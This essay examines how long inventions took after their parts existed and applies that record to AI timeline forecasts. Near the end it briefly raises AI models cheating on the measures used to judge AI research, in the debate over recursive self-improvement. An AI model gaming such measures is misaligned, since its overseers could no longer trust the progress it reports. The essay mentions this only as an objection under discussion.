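The longest gaps have several causes. Some of the inventions were early versions that hardly worked. John Loud's ballpoint pen of 1888 could have come much earlier, but it failed, and the useful pen is usually credited to László Bíró in 1938. Others had no market. Few people needed Elisha Otis's safety brake before there were powered elevators, and barbed wire was of little use until ranchers wanted to fence huge areas. Medical inventions such as the stethoscope and general anesthesia also came late. Potter suggests that people were reluctant to experiment on patients. With anesthesia they had good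 reason, since the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu blinded his wife while working out the dose.

That leaves a few inventions that would have been useful earlier but that nobody seems to have thought of. Potter's examples are the safety pin, Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes, and James Neilson's method of blowing hot air into iron furnaces.

Medical inventions had the longest average wait and electronic ones the shortest. The last thing missing was far more often a technology than a scientific discovery. The jet engine, for example, needed better compressors and heat-resistant steels, whereas radio needed Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of electromagnetic waves.

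### How far to trust an AI's dates

Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess and does not vouch for their accuracy, though he thinks most are probably right. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) notes that he published the prompt and the answers, so others can check each answer.

Some of the answers look doubtful. Claude judged that people could have built the dandy horse, or Laufmaschine, the wooden forerunner of the bicycle, in antiquity. But the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, and if it needed them, a gap of more than a thousand years mostly disappears. For the airplane, the analysis lists the light engine as the last missing part, although the Wrights spent most of their time on control, lift and propellers.

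The transistor shows how hard it is to identify a single limit on when an invention became possible. Potter wrote in a 2026 article that the transistor required a theory of how electrons behave in solids. In an earlier article, he wrote that Julius Lilienfeld, who patented a similar device in 1926, almost certainly could not have built one because the materials were not good enough. Both may be true, but a historian would date the point when the transistor became possible differently depending on which limit they used.

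Hindsight can make an AI's estimate of when an invention became feasible too early or too late. An AI that knows how the invention works may assume that knowledge was always available, which makes the date too early and the gap too long. It has also learned from histories that present each invention as the natural next step after another. If it treats the previous step as necessary when it was only convenient, the date comes out too late and the gap too short. Asking the same model again would not remove either error.

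The share of gaps under 50 years can stay about the same even if most of the dates are off by a decade or so. The claim that more than half are ten years or less is much more sensitive to such errors, because a ten-year error is at least as large as those gaps.

### Inventions that several people made at once

Simultaneous invention provides some evidence that does not depend on Claude. In the earlier article, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Potter searched the same list of about 190 inventions for ones that people had worked on independently. He counted descriptions and failed attempts only if the approach could plausibly have worked. He found more than one effort for 105 inventions, and more than one success or near-success for 72 of those. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

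Two people are unlikely to hit on the same thing within a few years if it has been possible for centuries. A close coincidence suggests that a new part, or a new need, had recently appeared for everyone. Suppose that independent inventors succeed at a steady rate of *λ* per year once an invention is feasible. The average wait for the first success is then 1/*λ*, and the chance that someone else succeeds within the next *w* years is

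$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda w}$$

Potter's 72 cases are 38% of his list. If the second success typically came within ten years of the first, *λ* is about 0.048 and the average wait is 21 years. If it came within two years, the average wait is about four years. Potter did not set a time limit and counted near-successes, so these figures show only that frequent coincidences fit waits of years or decades better than waits of centuries.

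Other estimates of how often people reinvent things are much lower. Potter reports Clancy's tentative estimate that an invention has about an 8% chance of being reinvented in the following decade, which by the same formula implies an average wait of 120 years. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that lists such as Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases, and a later collection of 261 by the sociologist Robert Merton, show that simultaneous discovery is possible but not how common it is.

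The most likely reason for the difference is that Potter's list contains only important inventions, and important problems attract many people. For an ordinary patent, a wait of 120 years would mostly mean that hardly anyone was trying. Some inventions were made by only one person, but Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that these are few and often result from an accident or an experimental error. Knowing which parts were available would not have let anyone forecast these inventions.

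Many failed attempts can also mean that a part is missing. More than 30 people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his. The idea was common for 45 years before any machine worked well.

### From an invention to a mass market

Business researchers have studied later stages, mostly to help companies predict sales. In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) measured the time from the last patent before launch to the first substantial sales for 32 household products sold in the United States. The average was 8.3 years and the median was 7. The electric knife took less than a year and the dishwasher took 23 years.

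Among the electronic products in the study, the six that needed new software or a network of users all took more than ten years, and averaged 13.5. They included radio, black-and-white television, the video recorder, the personal computer and the cellular phone. The other five, such as the calculator and the digital watch, averaged five years. This suggests that some delays came from waiting for other parts of the system. A video recorder is of limited use without recorded tapes, and a cellular phone does nothing without transmitters, so a system could still lack components after the last patent on the device.

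Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus measured the time from a new product's first sale until its sales suddenly took off. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), they argued that sales are low at first because the first versions are primitive. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (2007), by Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, lists the slow early period for 30 products. If take-off is counted as the year after that period, the average wait was about 14 years and the median 10. Compact disc players took two years and electric blankets took 37.

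According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, the number of competing firms rose before sales did in every market Agarwal and Bayus studied. Sales could grow without prices falling. Jet engine sales, for example, grew while prices rose, because the engines were getting much better. Some of the 14 years therefore went into turning a product that someone would buy into one that most customers could rely on, which is closer to integration than to diffusion.

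Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 31 household products in *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997) and found that recent ones took an average of six years to take off. Their sample left out industrial products such as the heat pump and the piezoelectric crystal, which took 22 and 32 years by Bayus's dates.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to the year when use reached 20% of its peak. This took from 20 years for flat-screen televisions to 69 for the car, with a median of 32. The median was 27 years for consumer and other end-use products and 43 for the four ways of generating electricity. Products that replaced something familiar took 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market, though each of these two groups has only four or five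 members.

*Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) reports the longest average. It traced 29 radical innovations from the initial concept to the mass market, which took at least 50 years on average. Of the firms that first sold an innovation, 76% failed to launch it in the broader market. Stages took longer when one firm led at the start and another at the end. Handing over the work may cause delay, but a long stage also gives the first firm more time to drop out.

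### Why 10 years and 50 years can both be right

The studies measure different intervals. Potter's figures are the only ones that approximate an integration lag, because they start at the feasible date, and they usually end at the demonstration. Golder and colleagues start with the concept, which can come long before the parts exist, and stop well into diffusion.

| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
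|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | 166 inventions, 1800–1970 | Earliest plausible date | Actual invention | 64% within 50 years, 18% over 100 |
| Potter | The same 166 | Earliest straightforward date | Actual invention | 90% within 50 years, over half within 10 |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 household products | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | Mean 8.3 years, median 7 |
| Bayus and colleagues | 30 consumer and industrial products | First sale | Sales take-off | Mean about 14 years, median 10 |
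| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | 20 to 69 years, median 32 |
| Golder and colleagues | 29 radical innovations | Initial concept | Mass market | Mean at least 50 years |

Several products appear in more than one study, which makes the effect of the clocks easy to see.

| Product | Last patent to first substantial sales (Kohli) | First sale to take-off (Bayus) | Prototype to 20% of peak use (Gross) |
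|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorder | 17 years (1958–1975) | 6 years (1974–1980) | 27 years (1956–1983) |
| Cellular phone | 13 years (1970–1983) | 3 years (1983–1986) | 29 years (1970–1999) |
| Dishwasher | 23 years (1889–1912) | 30 years (1915–1945) | – |
| Car | – | 19 years (1890–1909) | 69 years (1885–1954) |

The studies also differ on when a market begins. Gross and colleagues date the car's arrival on the market to the Ford Model T of 1908, while Bayus and colleagues treat 1908 as the last year of a slow period that began in 1890.

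The 69 years measured for the car depend partly on how many vehicles Americans owned decades later. They had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest figure up to then, and had reached 20% of that, about 52 million, in 1954. A researcher working in 1954 would have taken that year's 53 million as the peak and put the 20% mark at about 11 million, which was reached years earlier. Later growth in population and incomes raised the peak, but it didn't make cars any less widespread in 1954.

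The measured lag for solar power varies widely with the choice of endpoint. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954 and used a panel of them to power telephone lines in Georgia the following year. Panels first supplied the German grid commercially in 1991 and reached 20% of their peak capacity there in 2009. The lag from the 1954 cell was therefore one year, 37 years or 55 years. Physicists had known since the 1870s that light could produce a current in selenium, and counting from then would add about 80 years to each figure.

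Forecasters should therefore not use the 50-year average to predict when a system will first work, or Potter's ten years to predict when it will change the economy.

### Are the gaps getting shorter?

Potter finds that gaps have narrowed steadily. All 60 inventions on the list from after 1900 came within 50 years of their straightforward date, and 75% came within ten. Of the 30 inventions that came more than a century after they were plausible, 29 date from before 1900. Potter concludes that inventors are noticing opportunities sooner.

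But some of that narrowing would appear even if inventors were no quicker, because the gap cannot be longer than the time since the newest necessary part was invented. Bell Labs filed its patent for the transistor in 1948, so on a list that ends in 1970, no device that needs a transistor can have a gap of more than 22 years. A safety pin needs only wire, but many twentieth-century inventions depended on recent parts like the transistor.

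A growing supply of new possibilities has a similar effect. Imagine that half of all inventions appear five years after they become feasible and the other half appear after 100 years. If ten inventions become feasible each year, the average gap among those that appear in any year is 52.5 years. Now suppose that from 1900 onward 100 become feasible each year. In 1950, 50 quick inventions appear from the class of 1945, along with only five slow ones from the class of 1850:

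$$\frac{50 \times 5 + 5 \times 100}{55} \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

The average has fallen by almost three-quarters, although inventors are just as slow as before. The list stops in 1970, so it leaves out the other 50 inventions from the class of 1945, which will appear in 2045.

Potter's trend is probably real to some extent, since there were far more researchers in 1950 than in 1850 and they learned of one another's work faster. To measure it properly, he would have to group inventions by the year they became feasible and follow each group for the same length of time.

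Kohli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between a product's launch year and the time from patent to substantial sales, for launches between 1908 and 1983. Going by Bayus and colleagues' dates, however, the time from first sale to take-off averaged 19 years for the 15 markets that opened by 1941 and 9 years for the 15 that opened from 1946 on. These results are compatible because they cover different stages. Firms may have become better at improving and selling a product without becoming better at getting it to market.

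Here too, recent products had less time to show long delays. A product first sold in 1984 could enter Bayus's sample only if its sales had taken off by the time the researchers chose it. Kohli and colleagues report that products launched later reached their peak sales sooner, but their sales data end in 1992, so a product launched in 1975 could not show a wait of more than 17 years. Four of their products had not peaked by then. Gross and colleagues warn of the same problem with their newer technologies. If use of a technology is still growing, its current level is below its eventual peak, so the technology will seem to have reached 20% of its peak earlier than it did.

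### The inventions that are missing from the lists

Everything on these lists succeeded. Wikipedia's list contains only inventions with a large and lasting effect on history. Kohli and colleagues left out failures because sales data for them are hard to find, and Gross and colleagues chose technologies already in wide use. Agarwal and Bayus's 30 products all led to successful new markets. So these studies can't be used to estimate what share of feasible systems succeed.

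Survivorship bias also makes the measured lags too short. Suppose that every feasible project has a 5% chance of success each year, so the average wait is 20 years. Twenty years after a group of projects became feasible, 64% of them will have succeeded, after about nine years on average. A historian who studies only those successes will report a lag less than half the true average. The bias shrinks as more time passes, so it matters least for the oldest inventions on Potter's list and most for recent ones.

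Even the lists of successes include an unfinished case. Gross and colleagues count LED lighting as having taken 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, although in 2016 LEDs were only 0.6% of the bulbs installed in British homes and had not met the study's own criterion for completion. If LEDs take longer than 32 years, the median for the 13 technologies will rise from 32 years to as much as 39.

The four electricity technologies that Gross and colleagues studied do not include fusion power. Researchers have been building experimental fusion reactors since the 1950s, so fusion has already taken longer than the slowest of the four, solar power, which took 55 years. Adding fusion would raise the group's median only from 43 years to 46, but its average could not be calculated, because nobody knows how long fusion will take.

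## How well "all the ingredients exist" has predicted timing

For each system, the table counts time from when a well-informed person could reasonably have said that all the parts existed, whether or not that was true. It does so because a forecaster has to go by what seems ready at the time, without a historian's hindsight about when the last missing part arrived.

| System | When the parts seemed ready | What people overlooked or overrated | Years to demonstration | Years to useful system |
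|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1896, Lilienthal's last glides | Control, lift tables, propellers | 7 | 13 |
| Atomic bomb | 1940, Frisch–Peierls memorandum | Supply of fissile material, implosion | 5 | 5 |
| Fusion power | 1955, Bhabha's forecast | A plasma that holds its heat | 71, unfinished | 71, unfinished |
| Internet | 1974, Cerf and Kahn's paper | Agreement among network owners, congestion control | 3 | 9 |
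| mRNA vaccine | 1993, flu vaccine in mice | Modified nucleosides, safer lipids | 27 | 27 |
| Driverless taxi | 1995, long drives in Europe and the US | Software for rare events | 20 | 25 |
| Chat assistant | 2016, the chatbot boom | A strong language model, training on human feedback | 6 | 6 |
| Coding agent | 2023, AutoGPT | A model reliable over many steps | 1 | 2 |

The demonstration for the driverless taxi is a blind man's ride alone in Austin in 2015. For the coding agent, it is SWE-agent, which in 2024 fixed one in eight of the bugs it was tested on. The starting dates, when someone could first have argued that all the ingredients existed, are judgments. The date could be as early as 1885 for the airplane or as late as 2007 for driverless cars.

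If "soon" means within five years, the ingredients argument was right about the demonstration for three of the eight systems and about the useful system for two. If it means within ten years, the argument was right about the demonstration for five and about the useful system for four.

### Which premise failed

The argument needs a complete list of parts, parts that are good enough, routine assembly and someone to pay.

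The list of ingredients was incomplete for the airplane and the mRNA vaccine. Most of the Wrights' rivals left out control, and in 1993 nobody knew that modified nucleosides mattered. For fusion, driverless taxis, chat assistants and coding agents, people listed the right parts but overrated at least one of them. The bomb's physicists made both mistakes. They left out the neutron source and wrongly thought they had a good way to separate isotopes.

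Joining the parts was the main difficulty only for the internet, where network owners took more than 15 years to settle on one protocol. It also caused the bomb project's worst setback, when Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the gun design.

Funding was rarely the main obstacle in these cases, though it was in others. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858. The next working cable took another eight years, mostly because of a lack of support (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

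In seven of the eight cases, the system was not yet feasible when the parts seemed ready, and most of the wait was for a missing component. But a missing component did not always mean a long wait. The bomb's builders could get theirs by spending more money on plants, whereas biologists in 1993 could not have discovered the need for modified nucleosides just by spending more.

The argument did hold in a few cases. Cerf and Kahn's paper led to a demonstration in three years. In January 2020 vaccine developers had a tested platform and needed only the virus's sequence, and they had a useful vaccine eleven months later. GPT-3 led to ChatGPT in two and a half years. After July 1944, when Los Alamos knew exactly what it lacked, General Groves forecast when the two bombs would be ready to within weeks. In each case people had already built most of the system or something very similar.

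The Flyer and Claude Code followed quickly once the last part was ready, but hindsight makes some of the lags between last part and working system short. A historian who looks for the last missing part will tend to settle on something that arrived just before the success. A forecaster can't use these lags without knowing which part is the last.

### What it takes to show that the parts exist

In a Roots of Progress essay on standards of evidence, Crawford argues that a historian who claims an invention could have come much earlier must check every part, material and manufacturing process, not just the main components, and rule each one out as the thing that held the invention back. Someone who says today that all the parts of a future system exist is making the same claim about the present, without a finished machine to check it against.

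Crawford's main example is the aeolipile, a ball spun by escaping steam, which Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. It is a turbine that produces very little torque, or turning force, so it doesn't show that the Romans could have had steam engines, as some people conclude. According to an analysis Crawford cites, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. Crawford suspected a large difference before finding the figure, because Newcomen and Watt were capable people who worked hard on the problem and probably wouldn't have built large, complicated piston engines if a small spinning ball could do the job.

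If capable people with a strong motive repeatedly fail to build a system from the available parts, forecasters can infer that a part is probably missing, even if nobody can name it. This would have been a useful warning about airplanes in 1900 and driverless cars in 2018.

Crawford also says the best evidence that the lack of one part held an invention back is a combination of strong demand, several earlier attempts, a measurable improvement in performance, and a new part that accounts for the improvement. The computer meets all four conditions. Armies wanted faster calculation during the Second World War, and engineers had already built slower machines. ENIAC divided numbers about 600 times as fast as IBM's electromechanical Harvard Mark I because it used vacuum tubes instead of magnetic relays.

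Of the eight systems in the table, the coding agent comes closest to this standard. AutoGPT failed although its users wanted it to work, while newer models succeeded in an even simpler scaffold. The evidence from mRNA vaccines is weaker, because CureVac's disappointing vaccine differed from the successful ones in dose as well as chemistry. The Wrights' airplane had better control, lift tables and propellers than its rivals all at once, so no one can say how much each contributed.

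Crawford is not surprised when a commercial product takes a decade or more to follow an enabling technology, or two or three decades if the enabling step was a scientific discovery. The seven finished waits in the table, from 2 to 27 years, fit that expectation, but the conclusion usually drawn from "all the ingredients exist", that the system will arrive soon, does not.

### Ideas behind their time, and the maser

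Some inventions came late even though all their parts already existed. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls them "ideas behind their time". In a 2010 post on Marginal Revolution, he gave the example of randomized clinical trials, which Aristotle or one of his students might have thought of. Another example was "bullet time", the film effect in which many cameras around a subject fire at the same moment. Filmmakers could have used it widely long before *The Matrix* in 1999. Tabarrok suspects that such ideas face an extra obstacle, because people ask why nobody has already done something if it is such a good idea.

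These cases seem to be uncommon. After reading Potter's estimates, Tabarrok concluded on Marginal Revolution in 2026 that people tend to invent useful technologies quite quickly once they are possible. The exceptions included reinforced concrete and the late medical inventions on Potter's list. Clinical trials and bullet time also differ from most things people forecast today, because few people were trying to invent them.

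The maser is a more worrying case for a forecaster, because it had a use and physicists came close to it for decades. A maser amplifies microwaves, and a laser does the same with light. Both rely on stimulated emission, which Einstein proposed in 1916. When a wave of the right frequency passes a molecule that has extra energy, the molecule can release that energy into the wave. Molecules in the lower energy state absorb energy from the wave instead. If more than half the molecules are in the higher state, the wave gains energy overall. A metal cavity around the molecules reflects the wave back through them, so the wave grows until it loses energy to the walls as fast as it gains it from the molecules.

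Physicists knew about stimulated emission, and in the 1920s Rudolf Ladenburg's group in Germany came very close to discovering amplification in neon experiments. Engineers had been building electrical oscillators, which turn a steady supply of energy into a regular wave, since 1912. According to *Laser physics* (Lamb, Schleich and colleagues, 1999), electrical engineers understood some features of the maser much better than many physicists did, but few engineers understood stimulated emission. Charles Townes, whose group built the first maser, thought the maser was delayed because the two fields were "not sufficiently acquainted" (*Ideas and stumbling blocks in quantum electronics*, 1984).

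Townes worked on radar at Bell Labs during the war, then used surplus radar equipment to study how molecules absorb microwaves, a field called microwave spectroscopy. In the spring of 1951, on a park bench in Washington before a committee meeting on how to produce shorter waves, he worked out a design for the maser in about ten minutes. It used a beam of ammonia molecules. Two years into the work, two Nobel laureates in his department told him to stop wasting money. The maser worked about three months later, and his group described it in 1954. Groups in Maryland and at the Lebedev Institute in the Soviet Union, which also worked on microwave spectroscopy, had the same idea at about the same time.

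The length of the maser's delay depends on the starting date. The usual date is 1916, which gives a wait of 38 years. Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, questions that date, asking whether any physicist of Einstein's day would have known the idea of amplifying a wave, since researchers had only just begun to explore vacuum tubes. Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, judges that the technology of the 1930s was sufficient for some lasers, such as the relatively simple helium-neon laser. That laser was not built until 1961, a delay of two or three decades.

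Lack of contact between the fields probably does not explain the whole delay. The maser also had to wait for microwave equipment, which the war produced along with physicists who knew how to use it. The explanation is stronger for the helium-neon laser, which did not need radar equipment, although its builders had learned a good deal from the maser. The maser also needed someone who understood all the components, a requirement people rarely include when they list them. Both ideas were in print by 1935, but few people knew both.

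### Poor first versions and divided experts

The doubts about the maser fit a pattern Korzekwa noticed while studying major advances for the research group AI Impacts. Experts often disagree about what will work right up until something does. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some of the Manhattan Project's scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely. Korzekwa adds that these groups usually agreed on the outlines of the problem and mostly knew what they did not know.

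Korzekwa also observes that the first version of a technology is usually almost useless. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. This is partly because builders have to give up most other qualities to reach a milestone at all, and partly because an impractical design is easier to get working. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals were working on designs that were more useful but harder to get right.

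Improvement then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50 years to double it again, and aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually came shortly before the famous one, though this might only reflect how fast technology in general was speeding up.

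One common mistake is to dismiss a bad first version, as many people did with AutoGPT, when a much better one is close. Another is to take expert doubt as a sign that a system is far off. Experts have disagreed about fusion for decades too, so disagreement is weak evidence about timing in either direction. The table only modestly supports the idea that the hard part is over after the demonstration. Driverless taxis took 20 years to reach a demonstration and 5 more to become useful, but the airplane took 7 and then 6, and the internet took 3 and then 6.

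Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically and put the chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong at about 50%. The sample came from a list of candidates for sudden jumps in progress, many of them suggested by the public, and the selection favored advances with clear measures of performance. Computer chips do not fit the pattern of faster improvement, since they improved very smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology.

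### Turning the record into a forecast

Crawford treats invention as a random process that demand and research effort speed up. A reader of The Roots of Progress objected that anyone using such a model can attribute any delay to social conditions after the fact, so nothing could prove it wrong. Giving a numerical success rate makes the forecast easier to check.

Suppose that every system whose parts seem ready has the same yearly rate of success, *λ*. The chance that it is still unfinished after *t* years is e^(−λt). A system finished at time *t* contributes λe^(−λt) to the probability of the whole record, and an unfinished one contributes only e^(−λt). If *D* systems are finished and all the systems together, finished or not, have waited *T* years, the record as a whole has probability

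$$L = \lambda^D e^{-\lambda T}$$

This is largest when

$$\lambda = \frac{D}{T}$$

The best estimate of the rate λ is therefore the number of successes divided by the total years waited. Rodríguez's *Censoring and The Likelihood Function* explains that statisticians use the same formula for death rates. The chance of success within the next *h* years is then 1 − e^(−λh), the same formula as for simultaneous inventors.

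If five systems took 7, 10, 15, 15 and 20 years to complete after their components were available, the completion rate is 5/67, or about 7.5% a year, and the chance of completion within five years is 31%. A sixth system that is still unfinished after 70 years adds 70 years but no completions, which lowers the rate to 5/137. The five-year chance is then 17%, so leaving out the one unfinished system nearly doubles the forecast.

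The next table applies the formula to the eight systems, with and without fusion power.

| Waits counted | Successes | Years waited | Rate per year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To demonstration, without fusion | 7 | 69 | 10.1% | 40% | 64% |
| To demonstration, with fusion | 7 | 140 | 5.0% | 22% | 39% |
| To useful system, without fusion | 7 | 87 | 8.0% | 33% | 55% |
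| To useful system, with fusion | 7 | 158 | 4.4% | 20% | 36% |

Judging only by these eight cases, a system whose parts seem ready has about a one in five chance of becoming useful within five years. Excluding fusion, the ten-year figure is 55%, close to Potter's finding that more than half of inventions came within ten years of becoming straightforward to build. Potter's list also leaves out unfinished systems, but it counts from a date that can be identified only in hindsight.

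Changing the start dates barely affects the 20% estimate. Starting the airplane in 1885 lowers it to 19%, and starting driverless cars in 2007 raises it to 21%. The small number of cases creates much more uncertainty. By Rodríguez's variance formula, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8% a year, which gives a five-year chance of 6% to 32%. Even that range is rough, because the formula assumes a large sample.

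The failures missing from the sample are a bigger problem still. All eight systems are famous, and fusion is the only unfinished one. Adding three systems that had each waited 50 years without success would cut the five-year chance to 11%. Abandoned projects are harder to include, because the formula assumes that the end of observation is unrelated to a system's prospects. That is reasonable for fusion, where the count stops only because the year is 2026, but not for a project whose backers gave up because it was going badly.

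### What a constant rate leaves out

The largest omission in counting calendar years is effort. A year of the Manhattan Project, with more than 100,000 workers at its peak, counts the same as a year in which Neddermeyer's small group tried implosion on its own. A report for the funder Open Philanthropy found that estimates depend heavily on what is counted. Its central estimate of the chance of advanced AI doubled when it counted the growth in researchers' work instead of calendar years.

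In 1976 the US energy research agency, ERDA, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which set out a schedule and the budget it required. Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the plan offered the prospect of fusion electricity on the grid by 2000, but the government never carried out the law. If fusion's 71 years contained only as much work as 20 years at the pace of the other projects, the five-year chance in the last row of the table would rise from 20% to 28%. The 20-year figure is invented, and progress would not have increased in proportion to funding.

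The rate may also change as a system gets older. A constant rate gives fusion power the same 20% chance in its next five years as a system whose parts seemed ready yesterday. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* compares this with a rule in which the rate at age *T* is 1/*T*, so that it falls as time passes. Under that rule, a system that has waited *T* years has a chance of

$$\frac{h}{T+h}$$

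of succeeding in the next *h* years, which for fusion is 5/76, or about 7%.

The average success rate can fall even if no system becomes harder to complete, because the easy ones finish first. Suppose half of all systems succeed at 20% a year and the other half at 1%. The average rate starts at 10.5%. After 20 years, nearly all the easy systems are complete, and the average rate among those left is 1.4%.

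But a falling rate would be the wrong choice if people are steadily solving the problem. Driverless taxis arrived after 25 years partly because of what developers had learned in that time. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a related criticism of forecasts based on age alone. For a new play, such a forecast ignores the first reviews and how long a producer will pay for a losing show. Similarly, a fusion forecaster knows that SPARC should soon start operating, and should then revise the estimate sharply up or down depending on the results.

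### Signs that a lag will be short

A forecaster who knows more than the length of the wait can look for signs that separated the quick cases from the slow ones.

The most useful predictor of timing is a measured quantity approaching a known threshold. Grace's example is intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean. In the years before 1957, rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so anyone following both trends could have predicted that missiles would suddenly overtake bombers. In contrast, nobody in 1993 had a number that would show when mRNA vaccines were ready for people. Fusion has had such a number since 1955, but each new data point can require another billion-dollar machine.

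It also helps if someone has recently built a close relative of the system. Maiman chose ruby for the first laser because he already knew the material from masers. Whinnery recounts that researchers demonstrated gas and semiconductor lasers within two years of that laser. The vaccine developers of 2020 had the same advantage. But a close relative can still mislead about how soon a useful system will arrive if that system has to meet a harder test. For example, Moderna's flu vaccine came five years and eight months after its COVID-19 vaccine.

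A third sign is that the builders can name the missing part and know that more money or labor will produce it. The bomb project was in this position with uranium-235. Driverless car developers could also name their missing part, software that handles rare events, but no one knew how much driving it would take to develop it.

Several groups succeeding at nearly the same time is stronger evidence that the ingredients were ready than several groups trying. Four groups announced working gallium arsenide lasers in 1962. Many groups tried to fly in the 1890s, and many companies planned robotaxis in the 2010s, but most failed. Earlier failures do not prove that the wait will be long, however. *Timing Technology* points out that many successful startups had a long list of failed predecessors. Investors in Pets.com were right that Americans would spend a great deal online, but they lost their money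 because they were too early.

The wait tends to be shorter when builders can test the whole system cheaply, quickly and under realistic conditions. Developers of coding agents could do this, and the Wrights largely could with their gliders. Cheap but unrealistic tests are less informative. For example, the internet's small early networks ran well for years without revealing the congestion problem of 1986.

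## What the record implies for AI timelines

Forecasts of AGI, here meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, now range from 2027 to the 2040s. Some forecasters think that all the parts exist and that AI companies will soon finish combining them. Others accept that the parts may exist but expect that combining them and spreading the resulting systems will be slow. A third group thinks that researchers have yet to find a necessary part.

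### Brains, birds and engines

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, used the airplane to argue that AGI might be near. Skeptics often list things that brains do and artificial networks don't, such as learning from a few examples. Kokotajlo answered that someone in the 1890s could have made a similar list about birds, which flap, soar and regrow their feathers. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a crude one would work, so the brain's complexity is little evidence that AGI is hard to build.

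On Kokotajlo's account, engine power per pound determined the decade in which people first flew, while the Wrights' insight determined only who did it first. Kokotajlo's data show that people flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per pound. For AI, the corresponding quantities would be network size and amount of training. Once companies can train a network as large as a brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime, working out the remaining details might take only a few years. Kokotajlo offered the comparison as weak evidence.

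The history of the airplane only partly supports Kokotajlo's argument. Langley's engine had nearly four times the power per pound of the Wrights', but his machine fell into the river twice. Kokotajlo also argued that spare power makes it easier to find a design that works. His example was a simple craft with rotors, kept steady by a low center of gravity. He corrected the post after a reader pointed out that a low center of gravity does not steady such a craft. Even with more power, the builders would still have had to solve the problem of control.

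We can also check the training half of the comparison. A common estimate is that a computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a brain, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a lifetime comes to

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By that measure, developers have had enough computation for almost four years, a little longer than the Wrights took to get from their first glider to the Flyer. Network size is harder to check because the leading companies no longer publish it. By Kokotajlo's count, the largest network of 2021 was a thousandth the size of a brain.

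Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the ingredients argument more directly in June 2024. He thought that models already had abilities they could not use, and called the work of releasing them "unhobbling". It included giving models tools, a longer memory and time to reason before answering. With these changes, more computing and better algorithms, he found it plausible that models would do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Reasoning models and useful coding agents arrived within a year, so his list was a good one. But AutoGPT had already shown that tools and a loop do little for a model that makes too many mistakes, and some of the apparent gains from unhobbling came from better models.

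Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems. In the autumn of 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. In mathematics, models do best on well-defined problems with checkable answers, and Patel argues that AI research is largely like that. A company can measure whether a new method trains a better model without knowing why it does.

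Patel also argues that much of AI research consists of connecting existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since they already knew about attention, the mechanism at its core. Physicists were slow to build the maser partly because few people knew both of the fields it drew on, and a model trained on the literature of every field should not have that limitation.

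Critics replied that AI research is harder to check than mathematics. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's view that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also studied why the first stage of training improved between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the gain than better network designs did, and that the data improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering and generating text. Patel's answer is fair for that first stage but weaker for skills such as judging an experiment, which nobody can measure as cleanly and which agents did badly at in Epoch AI's test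 on real work.

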